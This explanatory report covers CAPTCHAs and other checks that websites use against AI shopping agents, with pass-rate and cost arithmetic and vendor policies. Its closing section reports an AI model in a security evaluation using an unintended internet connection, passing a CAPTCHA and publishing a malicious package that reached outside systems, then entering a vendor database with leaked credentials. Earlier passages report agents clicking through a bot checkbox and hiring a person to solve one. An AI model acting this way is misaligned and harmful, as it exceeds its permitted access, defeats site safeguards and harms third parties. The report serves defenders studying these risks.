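# Challenges that stop AI agents but not humans, and whether they hold up as models improve

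## What is a challenge that stops an AI agent, and what is it meant to achieve?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, such as opening pages, filling in forms and putting goods in a cart. A challenge is a test that a website or app shows during such a task and that the visitor must pass to continue. The best-known kind is the CAPTCHA, an automated test designed to be easy for people and hard for programs. Websites have used CAPTCHAs against scripts since the late 1990s. Agents that shop for ordinary customers now face the same tests.

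In Android Authority's *Welcome to dystopia* (2025), a reviewer told ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI had just released, to buy everything for a homemade pizza from Walmart. Almost at once, the agent met a screen on Walmart's site that required a human to press and hold a button. Without trying to pass it, the agent asked the reviewer to take over the browser. About ten seconds later the screen was gone and the agent was back at work. The cart was full within four minutes. At checkout the agent handed over control again for another CAPTCHA, a login and the payment details. The reviewer chose not to log in, so the order was not placed.

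That stop at checkout combined different kinds of checks. A login establishes who someone is. Course notes from Rutgers University explain that a CAPTCHA tries to establish whether the user is a person or a script. An agent that has the password can get through a login, but whether it gets through a CAPTCHA depends on what it can do and what its developer lets it do.

A challenge also differs from a hard block, a refusal that the visitor cannot lift by doing anything on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* reports that on 20 September 2026, shoppers who sent Meta's agent Muse to Amazon got a page stating that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's conditions of use. The message included no test for the agent or its user to pass.

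### What happens when an agent meets one

The agent works in a loop: it observes the page, reasons about it, acts, and observes again. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, design puzzles against GUI agents, meaning agents that work through the screen by clicking, typing and dragging as a person would. They write the loop down as an extended version of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. At step t the live page is in some state sₜ, which the agent never sees whole. It receives an observation oₜ, which in their main tests consists of a screenshot, the page's address and dimensions, and a filtered list of the elements on the page that respond to input. The agent then updates its workspace xₜ, a running memory of the task:

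xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the model's deliberation at that step, if any. The model also picks a browser action, and the page moves to its next state. When the attempt ends, a verifier returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

Writing it out this way makes it easier to see where an attempt goes wrong. An agent can look at the right part of the screen and still choose the wrong kind of action. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a jigsaw-like puzzle required the visitor to drag a piece into place. The agent scrolled and evaluated the page, then clicked the submit button at step six without dragging anything.

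A challenge can end in four ways. The agent may pass, as ChatGPT's agent did when it clicked through a Cloudflare checkbox in July 2025, according to PC Gamer's *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'*. It may fail, as with the jigsaw. It may stall, meaning it makes no further progress, whether or not it tells a person. Or there may be a handover, where the agent stops and a person takes control of the session, as at Walmart's front door.

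On real errands, a stuck agent is weak evidence that a challenge worked. In November 2026, Reuters had Muse buy presents for five fictional relatives on a $200 budget, and described the results in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026). Muse hit a dead end 11 times when finalising purchases. Not all of these were stalls at a challenge, because one of the shops involved, Kohl's, does not support purchases by outside agents at all. Muse also tried and failed three times to buy a skincare set from Ulta, then completed a purchase from Sephora instead, so the customer still got a present. Ulta said that its automated protections had blocked some of the requests, while Meta disputed that Ulta was blocking Muse. Agents also get stuck when there is no challenge. The Android Authority reviewer watched ChatGPT's agent loop "countless times" until someone stepped in.

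The website has even less information about this than the user does. Its server receives a correct answer whether the agent solves the challenge or hands it over to the user to solve, and an agent that stalls looks much like a customer who left.

### Keeping abuse out and returning a decision

These tests were originally meant to keep out abusive automation. *CAPTCHA*, the 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues that set out the theory, gives the example of Slashdot's November 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. Each school finished with more than 21,000 votes, with MIT ahead by 124, while no other school reached 1,000. Bots also abused free email services by signing up for thousands of accounts every minute.

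"Grinch bots" are programs that buy up scarce toys and consoles for resale. Many online retailers use CAPTCHAs against them, according to FOX 26 Houston's *AI enabling more 'grinch bot' attacks on popular gifts, researchers say*. In cases like these, the person behind the program is an adversary, and most of the harm comes from volume. The site wants to keep the program out. Slashdot, for example, was not trying to get the ballot-stuffers to vote by hand instead.

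A delegated agent, one that acts at a user's request, raises a different concern. The shop is willing to sell to the customer, but NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?* describes the difficulty of establishing who is operating the account and whether the customer really approved the purchase. A challenge works here if it brings the customer back when the agent is about to act in the customer's name. Stalling a grinch bot is as good as any other outcome, but stalling a delegated agent is a poor result because the customer's errand goes undone and the shop loses the sale.

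Websites often pursue the second aim with tools built for the first, or stop delegated agents without meaning to. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that human-verification checks at Walmart interrupted Muse even though Walmart was one of Meta's retail partners. Walmart said it had not intended the checks to stop the assistant. Zillow, a property site, has acknowledged that its anti-scraping defences sometimes catch agents that it otherwise permits. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, told The Verge that companies built these mechanisms against bots that try to scam or hack, and that users' own agents set off the same defences, according to Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026).

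The pizza errand shows how widely the aims can differ. The press-and-hold screen at the entrance returned control to the user, but the cart was still empty and there was nothing to decide. The stop at checkout came just before payment, and there the reviewer decided not to buy. A shop that wants the user to approve purchases has good reason to stop the agent at checkout and little use for a stop at the entrance. The entrance is the sensible place for a challenge if the shop is worried about scrapers.

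Returning a decision to a person doesn't strictly require testing whether a visitor is human, either. In the Reuters trial, Muse asked for approval before completing purchases. In TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse AI agent*, the agent asked for an Amazon login before buying a pair of shorts, and the reviewer felt that the choice to spend money stayed with the person. Meta built those stops into Muse, but a shop can't be sure that the next agent will have them, which is an argument for the shop having some stop of its own.

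### The 2003 definition and its wager

Von Ahn and colleagues first define a CAPTCHA in plain words, as a program that can generate and grade tests that most humans can pass and current computer programs cannot. The formal version has several parts:

- A test V is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of the human population passes it with probability greater than β. Only an experiment with people can establish this.
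- An AI problem is a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the right answers. It is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program answers correctly with probability at least δ within time τ, and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.
- V is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and if anyone who has a program that passes V with probability greater than η can use it to build a solution to a hard AI problem.

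The argument depends on the last condition, which is modelled on cryptography. Cryptographers cannot prove that factoring large numbers is infeasible, so they assume it and show that breaking the cipher would mean factoring the numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues replace factoring with a problem such as reading distorted words. They call the result a win-win situation because either nobody breaks the test and websites can use it to tell people from programs, or somebody does and a useful AI problem is solved.

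The wager holds only if the attacker knows everything about the test except the random numbers used to generate each instance. Suppose a test drew paragraphs from a secret book and asked the visitor to judge whether they made sense. Someone who got hold of the book could pass without advancing AI, so the paper does not count this as a CAPTCHA. By the same standard, a system that depends on keeping its detection signals private is not a CAPTCHA either, even if it is labelled as one.

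The wager favors AI researchers more than a shop, because when programs learn to read warped text, the field gains better text-reading software and the shop is left without a test. The authors acknowledge that this is likely to happen. They point out that no one can prove that a program cannot pass a test that people pass, since the human brain is itself such a program, and that many AI researchers expect all hard AI problems to be solved eventually. But they argue that a CAPTCHA only has to hold for the short time in which the visitor answers it. A program written next year cannot undo today's protection, and the website can switch to a different hard problem, as long as a suitable one exists. The word "current" in the definition also means that a test can stop being a CAPTCHA even if its code stays the same.

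### From distorted text to risk scores

The search engine AltaVista built the first practical test of this kind in 1997, when spammers were automatically submitting pages to raise their rankings. Andrei Broder's team made submitters retype distorted text that character-recognition software could not then read. The Carnegie Mellon group coined the name CAPTCHA in 2000. Its EZ-Gimpy test, which showed one warped word from a list of 850, became popular at Yahoo as a defence against automated sign-ups. In 2007 von Ahn's team launched reCAPTCHA, which showed one word the system already knew and one from a scanned book that software had failed to read, so visitors helped digitise the book by typing. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009. By 2014, according to the Rutgers notes, Google's own machine learning could solve such images with 99.8% accuracy.

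Image grids followed, in which the visitor selects every square with a bus or a bridge. In 2014 Google put a checkbox in front of the grid, along with software that checked cookies, network address, mouse movement and click timing, so that only suspicious visitors saw any pictures. Other vendors, including Arkose Labs, turned to logic puzzles in which the visitor rotates an object or matches icons, though Liu and colleagues report that frontier models now solve many of these older challenges. In 2018 version 3 of reCAPTCHA removed the checkbox too. It produces a risk score, an estimate from background signals of how likely a session is to be automated or abusive, and each website decides whether a bad score should lead to a visible challenge or a block. Some newer challenges contain no puzzle and require the visitor to show that a person is present, for example by scanning a code with a phone.

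### What a pass proves

Passing a challenge is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Take the odds that the solver is human before the test, and multiply them by the human pass rate divided by the agent pass rate:

odds after = odds before × (human pass rate ÷ agent pass rate)

A pass rate here means the share of first attempts that succeed. If people pass 95% of the time and agents 5%, the factor is 19. If agents improve to 90% and people stay where they are, the factor falls to about 1.06, and a pass tells the website almost nothing. What a given factor is worth also depends on who was visiting in the first place:

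| Agent pass rate (people at 95%) | Factor | Chance a passer is human, if half of visitors are | Chance a passer is human, if one visitor in ten is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 95% | 68% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% | 17% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 10% |

A risk score roughly corresponds to the starting odds in this calculation, and the challenge supplies the factor. Services that challenge only suspicious sessions are testing a group in which agents are more common, towards the right of the table, so they need a large factor to conclude anything.

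The middle row bears on a claim by Liu and colleagues, who call even a 50% machine pass rate a critical failure. They argue that defenders must push the rate close to zero because one successful breach is enough to give an agent access to sensitive data. This argument is persuasive for abuse, where an attacker can try thousands of times, but less so for a delegated agent making a single purchase, where an unwanted pass results in one order that the customer did not confirm.

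Repeating the test can widen a gap that is too narrow. Von Ahn and colleagues give the case of a program that passes 10% of the time: if the website requires two passes in a row, its chance drops to 1%. With agents at 5%, two rounds raise the factor from 19 to 361, and about 90% of people still pass both. With agents at 90%, it takes 55 straight passes to get back to a factor of 19, and only about 6% of people would manage them all. The paper's more forgiving rule accepts anyone who passes more than a set number of rounds, which spares people who slip once or twice, but the number of rounds generally needed still grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two pass rates. Free retries pull the other way. If a visitor may try three times and needs one success, an agent with a 5% pass rate gets through about 14% of the time, and the factor drops from 19 to 7. (All of this treats attempts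 as independent, which is generous, since an agent that misreads a puzzle once may well misread the next one in the same way.)

The agent pass rate also doesn't distinguish agents that can't pass a challenge from agents that won't try. ChatGPT's agent never tried to hold down Walmart's button, so it would count as not passing whether or not it was able to. If OpenAI changed that behaviour, the factor could drop sharply and suddenly, even if the puzzle and the model's skill stayed the same.

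The calculation also concerns only whoever solved the test. The Rutgers notes describe businesses that pay people to answer CAPTCHAs for bots. In those cases, the verdict "human" is correct but useless to the website. Passing the test also doesn't show that the solver owns the account or approves of the purchase. At the entrance to Walmart's website, a person held the button for about ten seconds, and the agent then filled the cart.

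## Why challenge an agent instead of blocking it?

Unlike a hard block, a challenge lets visitors continue if they pass it. Cloudflare's *Actions*, part of the documentation for websites that route their traffic through the company, lists both as responses a site can choose. Whether a service should use a challenge instead of a block depends on how many real customers it flags by mistake, how much abuse costs it, and how often agents pass the challenge.

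### From allowing to blocking

A service has several options short of refusing a suspicious session. It can let the session through and keep a record, which Cloudflare recommends as a trial run before a site applies a harsher rule. It can let an agent through if it identifies itself. It can also slow the session down or require a multi-factor login. *Policy Engine Overview*, documentation from the bot-detection vendor HUMAN Security, lists both as possible responses.

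A service can also require the visitor's browser to do a computation, which is called proof-of-work. In a typical scheme, the server sends the browser a random string. The browser must find a number that, when combined with the string and run through a hash function (a function that scrambles its input unpredictably), gives an output beginning with d zero bits. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so the browser needs 2ᵈ guesses on average, while the server needs only one calculation to check the answer. Each extra zero bit doubles the average number of guesses. A 2024 edition of Cloudflare's documentation describes some of its challenges as "computationally complex".

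Proof-of-work doesn't distinguish people from agents. If each request takes a second of computing, it hardly delays a customer or a delegated agent placing one order. A scraper fetching a million pages needs about 12 days of processor time, but at 5 cents an hour that comes to about $14, which would not put off a scalper who hopes to make $100 on each console. Proof-of-work also doesn't bring the user back to make a decision, because the browser does the computation.

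Cloudflare's challenges come in three forms. A non-interactive challenge runs checks in the browser, usually in under five seconds, and requires nothing from the visitor. An interactive challenge requires a small action, such as clicking a button. With a managed challenge, Cloudflare chooses between those two based on signals from the browser. Cloudflare's *Challenges* states that the company does not use puzzles. A site that wants a customer to confirm something would need an interactive challenge, and even then an agent might click the button itself.

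Blocking returns an error code instead of the requested page. Cloudflare's paying customers can write their own text for the error page, so a block can at least tell shoppers to come back without their agent.

Google also offers both responses, but in different products. In April 2026 it launched Fraud Defense, the successor to reCAPTCHA, with what it calls an agentic policy engine. According to *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026), websites can use the engine to allow or block agents and users by risk score, type of automation and agent identity. Google Cloud's *Configure challenge policies* describes narrower rules, which a site writes for actions such as logging in or signing up. The first rule that matches applies. Scores run from 0.0 to 1.0, and lower scores are more suspicious. One sample configuration challenges logins that score below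 0.5 and sign-ups below 0.7, and another exempts Google's own agent from challenges.

Each of these rules results in "challenge" or "no challenge". To block a visitor, a site needs Google's separate firewall policies. A 2025 copy of Google Cloud's *reCAPTCHA firewall policies overview* lists their options as allow, block, or redirect to a challenge page. If no rule matches, both systems let the visitor through.

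The responses affect different visitors very differently:

| Response | Customer flagged by mistake | Delegated agent | Abusive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Notices nothing | Carries on | Carries on |
| Allow if identified | Has no agent identity to show, so needs another way in | Carries on if the site accepts its operator | Usually stays anonymous |
| Slow down | Waits | Waits, then usually finishes | Gets less done per hour |
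| Proof-of-work | Waits briefly | Waits briefly | Pays a little for every request |
| Challenge | Passes, or gives up | Passes, fails, stalls or hands over | Gets in as often as it can pass |
| Block | Loses the session | Leaves the user to start again by hand | Stays out until the site fails to recognise it |

### What the way out is worth

The main argument for a challenge is that detection makes mistakes. *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA* (Zhen and Hamilton, 2025) compares a product launch at which 10,000 customers each send an agent to buy one item with one at which a single scalper sends 10,000 agents to buy the whole stock. To a traditional security system, both look like the same attack. If the shop blocks the agents, it may turn away its best customers, but if it lets them all in, the scalper may buy everything. With a challenge, each customer can step in to solve one,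 while the scalper has to get through thousands. Google sells reCAPTCHA, so it has a reason to emphasize this problem, but the example seems sound. It does depend on the scalper's agents being unable to solve the challenges themselves.

Blocking also catches people who aren't using agents. In a 2024 copy of its documentation, Cloudflare warns that strict settings can block legitimate visitors or make them solve challenges. HUMAN Security suggests allow lists for suspected false positives, but a site can only list people it knows it has wrongly flagged. After a block, it often doesn't know, because the customer leaves and the block looks like a successful defence in the site's records.

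A challenge gives the site some evidence of how often a rule catches humans by mistake. Cloudflare's *Challenge solve rate (CSR)* defines the rate as the number of challenges solved divided by the number issued, and treats it as the rule's false positive rate. A 2024 edition of Cloudflare's documentation advised sites to reconsider a rule if the rate was above 3%, and to consider a block if it was close to zero. The current page keeps the formula but omits those thresholds. This suggests that a sensible order is to log first, then challenge, and block only when hardly anyone solves the challenge.

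A delegated agent that meets a challenge can hand it over to its user. Cloudflare ties a pass to the visitor and device that earned it, and rejects a solution to a managed challenge if it comes from a different network address than the one that received the challenge. If the agent runs on a remote server, the user therefore can't solve the challenge on a laptop and send the result to the agent. The user has to take over the agent's own browser, as the reviewer did on the pizza errand at Walmart.

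A challenge also lets the shop keep the sale. Zhen cites a projection from Shopify's 2025 retail report that AI shopping assistants will raise the average order value by 25%. A projection quoted in a product launch is weak evidence, but challenges make sense as long as some flagged sessions are worth keeping, even if agents don't bring in bigger orders.

### A worked example

Suppose a shop flags 1,000 sessions as suspicious. Of these, 200 are legitimate and worth $5 each. The other 800 are abusive, and each one that gets through costs the shop $2. These figures are invented.

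Letting everyone in costs 800 × $2 = $1,600. Blocking everyone costs 200 × $5 = $1,000 in lost business. A challenge has three costs. Suppose it causes $0.20 of friction per legitimate session, or $40 in total, and drives away 5% of those sessions, which loses another $50. The rest depends on s, the agents' pass rate:

cost of challenging = $90 + $1,600 × s

At a pass rate of 5%, challenging costs $170, far less than blocking. The two cost the same when the pass rate, s, is 910 ÷ 1,600, or about 57%. Above that rate, blocking is cheaper, but challenging still costs less than letting everyone in until agents pass about 94% of the time.

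The same calculation works for other services. Let L be the number of legitimate sessions, v the value of each, q the share of them lost to the challenge and c the friction per session. Let A be the number of abusive sessions and h the harm from each one that passes. Blocking becomes cheaper once the pass rate exceeds

s* = L × (v × (1 − q) − c) ÷ (A × h)

The 57% has no special standing, and changing one assumption at a time moves it a long way:

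| Change to the example | Cost of blocking | Cost of challenging | Blocking is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $90 + $1,600s | 57% |
| Each abusive pass costs $20 | $1,000 | $90 + $16,000s | 6% |
| Only 30 of the 1,000 sessions are legitimate | $150 | $13.50 + $1,940s | 7% |
| 500 of the 1,000 sessions are legitimate | $2,500 | $225 + $1,000s | Never |
| The challenge loses half of the legitimate sessions | $1,000 | $540 + $1,600s | 29% |

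The last row matters most if many of the legitimate sessions come from delegated agents, because challenging does little harm only if those agents hand over to their users instead of stalling.

The shop must also know the agents' pass rate, and the solve rate is a poor guide to it. Cloudflare explains that most automated traffic abandons a challenge immediately, which would put the agents' pass rate near zero. But the company calculates failures by subtracting solved challenges from issued ones, so a customer who gives up counts the same as a bot that never tried. It also assumes that whoever solves the challenge is a real visitor. In the worked example, a 5% pass rate for agents gives 190 solves by legitimate visitors and 40 by abusive agents, so the solve rate is 23%, close to the true 20% share of legitimate sessions. If the agents' pass rate rises to 57%, the solve rate rises to about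 65%. A site that followed Cloudflare's guidance might then conclude that it was challenging too many customers and loosen the rule when it should be considering a block.

### Retries, rate limits and expiry

So far each agent has had one attempt. If it may keep trying, and each try is independent of the last, its chance of at least one pass in k tries is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

An agent that passes 5% of the time has a 56% chance of having passed at least once after 16 tries and a 58% chance after 17, which is past the break-even point. At a pass rate of 1% it needs 84 tries to get past that point, at 20% it needs four, and at 40% it needs two. A low published pass rate therefore gives little assurance if the site lets visitors retry freely with new challenges. Cloudflare's non-interactive challenge, for example, shows another challenge page to a visitor who fails.

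Sites allow retries because people make mistakes. Suppose everyone behind the 5% of legitimate sessions lost in the example would have the same 95% chance of passing on a second try. Allowing that try cuts the loss from $50 to $2.50. It also raises the agents' chance of getting in from 5% to 9.75%, which adds $76 of abuse and leaves the shop slightly worse off. With these numbers, a second try saves more than it costs only if agents pass less than about 3% of the time.

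A rate limit caps the number of tries in a given period, which slows an agent down but may not keep it out. At five tries an hour, an agent with a 5% pass rate has a 23% chance of getting in within the first hour and a 99.8% chance within a day. To keep that chance below 57% permanently, the site would have to block the agent after 16 tries and recognize it if it returned. This is difficult because the site has to tie the limit to something like a network address, a device or an account. If the limit is per address, someone with 100 addresses gets 100 times as many tries. A delegated agent's tries are easier to count once it has logged in, because it uses its customer's account.

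When passes expire, solving one challenge gives an agent only temporary access. A visitor who solves a Cloudflare challenge gets a cookie that spares them further challenges for 30 minutes by default, and Cloudflare's *Challenge Passage* recommends a setting between 15 and 45 minutes. An agent that works around the clock would need 48 passes a day at the default setting. At a 5% pass rate, that means about 960 tries a day, whereas a permanent cookie would take about 20 tries in all. Expiry also means that a customer or a delegated agent may face the challenge again during a long task.

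Cloudflare also lets sites restrict visitors after they pass a challenge. A site can limit the number of requests made under one cookie, so that a machine cannot send too many after solving a single challenge. A visitor with the cookie can still face challenges triggered by a rate limit. An optional system called Precursor monitors behaviour during the session and can withdraw the pass early. For Turnstile, Cloudflare's embedded widget, the token that proves a pass works only once.

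In the worked example, a rate limit keeps k low, while expiry and limits on each pass reduce the $2 of harm per abusive pass. If expiry and per-pass limits halve that harm to $1, challenging costs $90 + $800s, which is less than the $1,000 cost of blocking even if every agent passes.

### Where a hard block makes more sense

Abuse of some actions costs too much to rely on a test that agents sometimes pass. If each abusive pass costs $200, as it might with a fraudulent transfer, blocking becomes cheaper than challenging once agents pass 0.6% of the time. A site can still limit the block to certain pages. Google's firewall policies work this way, and the sample policy blocks only a login page when the score falls below 0.5. A shop could do the same for changes of delivery address and leave its catalogue open.

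Repeated failure is another reason to block. A person who passes 95% of the time has about a one in 8,000 chance of failing three independent attempts in a row, while an agent with a 5% pass rate does so 86% of the time. Three failures are therefore strong evidence of an agent, and switching from challenges to a block at that point will seldom block a customer. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but someone whose disability rules out a particular puzzle may fail it every time.

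A service may also refuse agents as a matter of policy. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon began blocking Muse in September 2026, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalisation on Amazon's shopping pages. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. A challenge would do little about Amazon's complaints, because the customer could pass it and the agent would then continue.

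A shop may also have good commercial reasons to block agents, even when they do what its customers want. The AI company Perplexity, responding to a separate Amazon lawsuit, said that Amazon objects to agents because they don't look at advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. If that is right, an agent's order is worth less to Amazon than the same order placed by hand. In the worked example, if a legitimate session is worth 63 cents instead of $5, blocking is already cheaper than challenging at a pass rate of about 5%.

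Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant that can log into customers' accounts and place orders. On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that ban on 4 August.

The appeal depended on what it means to "access" a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains the reasoning. Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges therefore concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant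 as a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Act or its Californian counterpart. They left open the possibility of a different result if an agent had more autonomy or its developer's servers contacted the website directly.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December the district judge trimmed the amended suit but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The courts have not yet decided who is right overall.

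None of this obliges Amazon to serve agents. Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service, and it blocked Muse less than seven weeks after losing the appeal. Because hacking law is a less promising remedy, technical blocks probably matter more to a shop that wants no agents, but they work only against agents the shop can recognise.

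### Signed identity and its limits

Web Bot Auth is a standard under development that would let websites recognise agents. An agent's operator uses a private key to sign every request the agent sends, and the website checks the signature against a directory of public keys, according to ice-ice-bear (2026), a developer's blog. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, whereas anyone can copy the label that a browser usually sends to describe itself. The browser company Browserbase is promoting the standard with Cloudflare. Browserbase argues that websites should check whether a visitor is trustworthy instead of whether it is human, according to @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか?* (2026).

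A site may not need to challenge an agent that signs its requests. It can look up the agent's operator and apply its own policy, as Google's sample rule does when it exempts Google's own agent. Google's Fraud Defense also supports Web Bot Auth. A shop could use the same information to admit some operators' agents and refuse others, with much less risk of turning away an ordinary customer.

Web Bot Auth can verify the identity of an agent that signs its requests, but it can't make agents sign. People's browsers don't carry an agent's signature, so an unsigned request could come from a customer or from an agent trying to avoid detection. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity disguised Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. If the claim is true, a voluntary signature scheme would not have exposed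 the agent.

A valid signature identifies who runs the agent, but it doesn't show whether the customer approved this purchase. Zhen and Hamilton warn that a trusted identity is not enough, because someone may have taken over the agent or it may have gone rogue. They recommend also watching what the agent does.

Developers have a good reason to adopt the signing standard if websites spare signed agents from challenges, but a reason to keep their agents anonymous if signing mainly makes them easier to block. Amazon wants agents to operate openly and also wants the right to turn them away. These aims are consistent, but they give Meta little incentive to label Muse's requests.

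Signing also weakens the case for challenging everyone else. Suppose half of the 200 legitimate sessions in the worked example are delegated agents that sign, and the shop lets them through. The flagged group now holds 100 legitimate sessions and 800 abusive ones, and the point at which blocking becomes cheaper drops from 57% to 28%. But a shop that switches to blocking will turn away all 100 remaining legitimate sessions, which come from people browsing for themselves and agents whose operators haven't signed up.

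## Do agents hand control back when they meet a challenge?

A shop can use a challenge to hold up an agent, but it can't control whether the agent stops to ask for help or whether the customer responds before the session runs out. Both have to happen for the customer to come back to the screen.

These losses multiply. Suppose that agents stop and ask 80% of the time, that 70% of users respond in time, and that 95% of those pass. Only about 53% of delegated sessions then survive the challenge. If all 200 legitimate sessions in the earlier shop example came from delegated agents, blocking would become cheaper once abusive agents passed about 31% of the time, down from 57%. Agents that always stopped would raise that point only to 39%, because many users would still be away from their screens. (The figures are again invented.)

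### What developers say their agents do

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the plainest rule. Claude can work in a user's Chrome browser through an extension, and Anthropic says it pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to handle it. The user can do so right there because the browser window is visible. The extension shares the browser's existing logins, so Claude may not encounter a login page on sites where the user is already signed in. For later steps, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* states that Claude asks before taking financial, personal or work-critical actions, and it advises people not to use the extension for banking at all.

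OpenAI's wording is looser. In July 2026, its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described a remote browser in which a task "may stop" at a CAPTCHA, a sign-in page or a block on automated access. ChatGPT can then return the page or source so that the user can review what happened. This shows the user where the task stopped, but it's less useful than letting them take over a live session with the items still in the cart.

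ChatGPT agent, the product from the pizza errand, does let users take control of its browser during a task. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI tells users to enter passwords and other sensitive details in this "takeover mode". The agent normally works from screenshots of the browser, but OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't capture the passwords or sensitive data that a person types while in control. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, the agent also pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user is watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*.

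These rules apply to specific products, and a model may behave differently outside them. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, for example, three models from 2025 were told to solve Google's challenges and passed between 28% and 60% of the time.

Testing whether the products follow their own rules would mean sending them on many errands and counting how often they stop. Pass rates don't measure this, and most of the public evidence consists of single cases. hCaptcha's *Attack Prevention* describes a test of whether agents refuse malicious requests. In October 2025 the company reported that it had tried agents on 20 common abuse scenarios, including testing stolen cards and impersonating support staff, and that they attempted nearly every request. hCaptcha sells challenges, so it benefits if agents look dangerous. Complying with an abusive user is also different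 from pushing past a challenge on an honest user's errand. Still, a shop probably shouldn't rely on an agent to refuse an abusive user's instructions.

### The checkbox and the button

The evidence that ChatGPT agent clicked through a Cloudflare checkbox in July 2025 comes from screenshots in a Reddit post. While filling in a web form, the agent said it would click the "I am not a robot" box to complete the verification, then carried on. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT agent casually brushes aside ‘I am not a robot’ captcha* notes that the post gave no background on the task, so it's unclear whether the user had told the agent to deal with such checks.

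The same product stopped at Walmart's press-and-hold button and asked for help. The difference may be that a checkbox looks like any other part of a form, while a button that requires a human to hold it down is harder to mistake for one. OpenAI could also have changed the agent's instructions between the two errands. Two anecdotes can't settle which explanation is right, but they show that a user couldn't assume the agent would stop at every test.

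OpenAI's public statements at the time didn't clearly cover the checkbox. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) said the agent would prompt users to log in when needed, and The Independent reported OpenAI's assurance that it would always request permission before taking any action of consequence. An agent could reasonably treat ticking a box as inconsequential because it commits the user to nothing, even though the tick is the full answer to the website's test. A rule based on consequences for the user can therefore let an agent through a challenge meant to protect the site. Anthropic's rule avoids this gap by naming CAPTCHAs, as long as Claude recognises the checkbox as one.

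Agents can also ask a person for help without handing control back to whoever is responsible for the task. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 asked a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the image puzzle

A longer case comes from a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. It had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. To do that, it needed a PyPI account. The model was running unattended, and no person took a turn.

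*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press account of the model's attempt at an image puzzle, in which it had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. The model kept going over the same images and doubting its conclusions, and it took so long that the challenge expired and it had to start again. At one point it speculated that the test might be "broken by design". *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) summed up the finding as a CAPTCHA stumping a bot. However, the model eventually registered an account and published the package.

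It is hard to establish how long the CAPTCHA delayed the model. A later and fuller assessment by Anthropic numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1,881. The model settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69 and published the package between actions 1,395 and 1,450, so more than 1,300 actions, or about 70% of the run, came in between. The model spent many of these on obstacles other than the CAPTCHA. It tried email providers from roughly action 85 to 300, looked for a phone number from 300 to 560, and briefly tried to get money to pay for one. Anthropic's timeline has no separate entry for the CAPTCHA, so the total is only an upper limit on the delay, which could have been far shorter. The runs in this incident and three similar ones each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

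A delay is most useful if someone notices it, but nobody was watching here, so the extra hours gave no one a chance to step in. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour of publication, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

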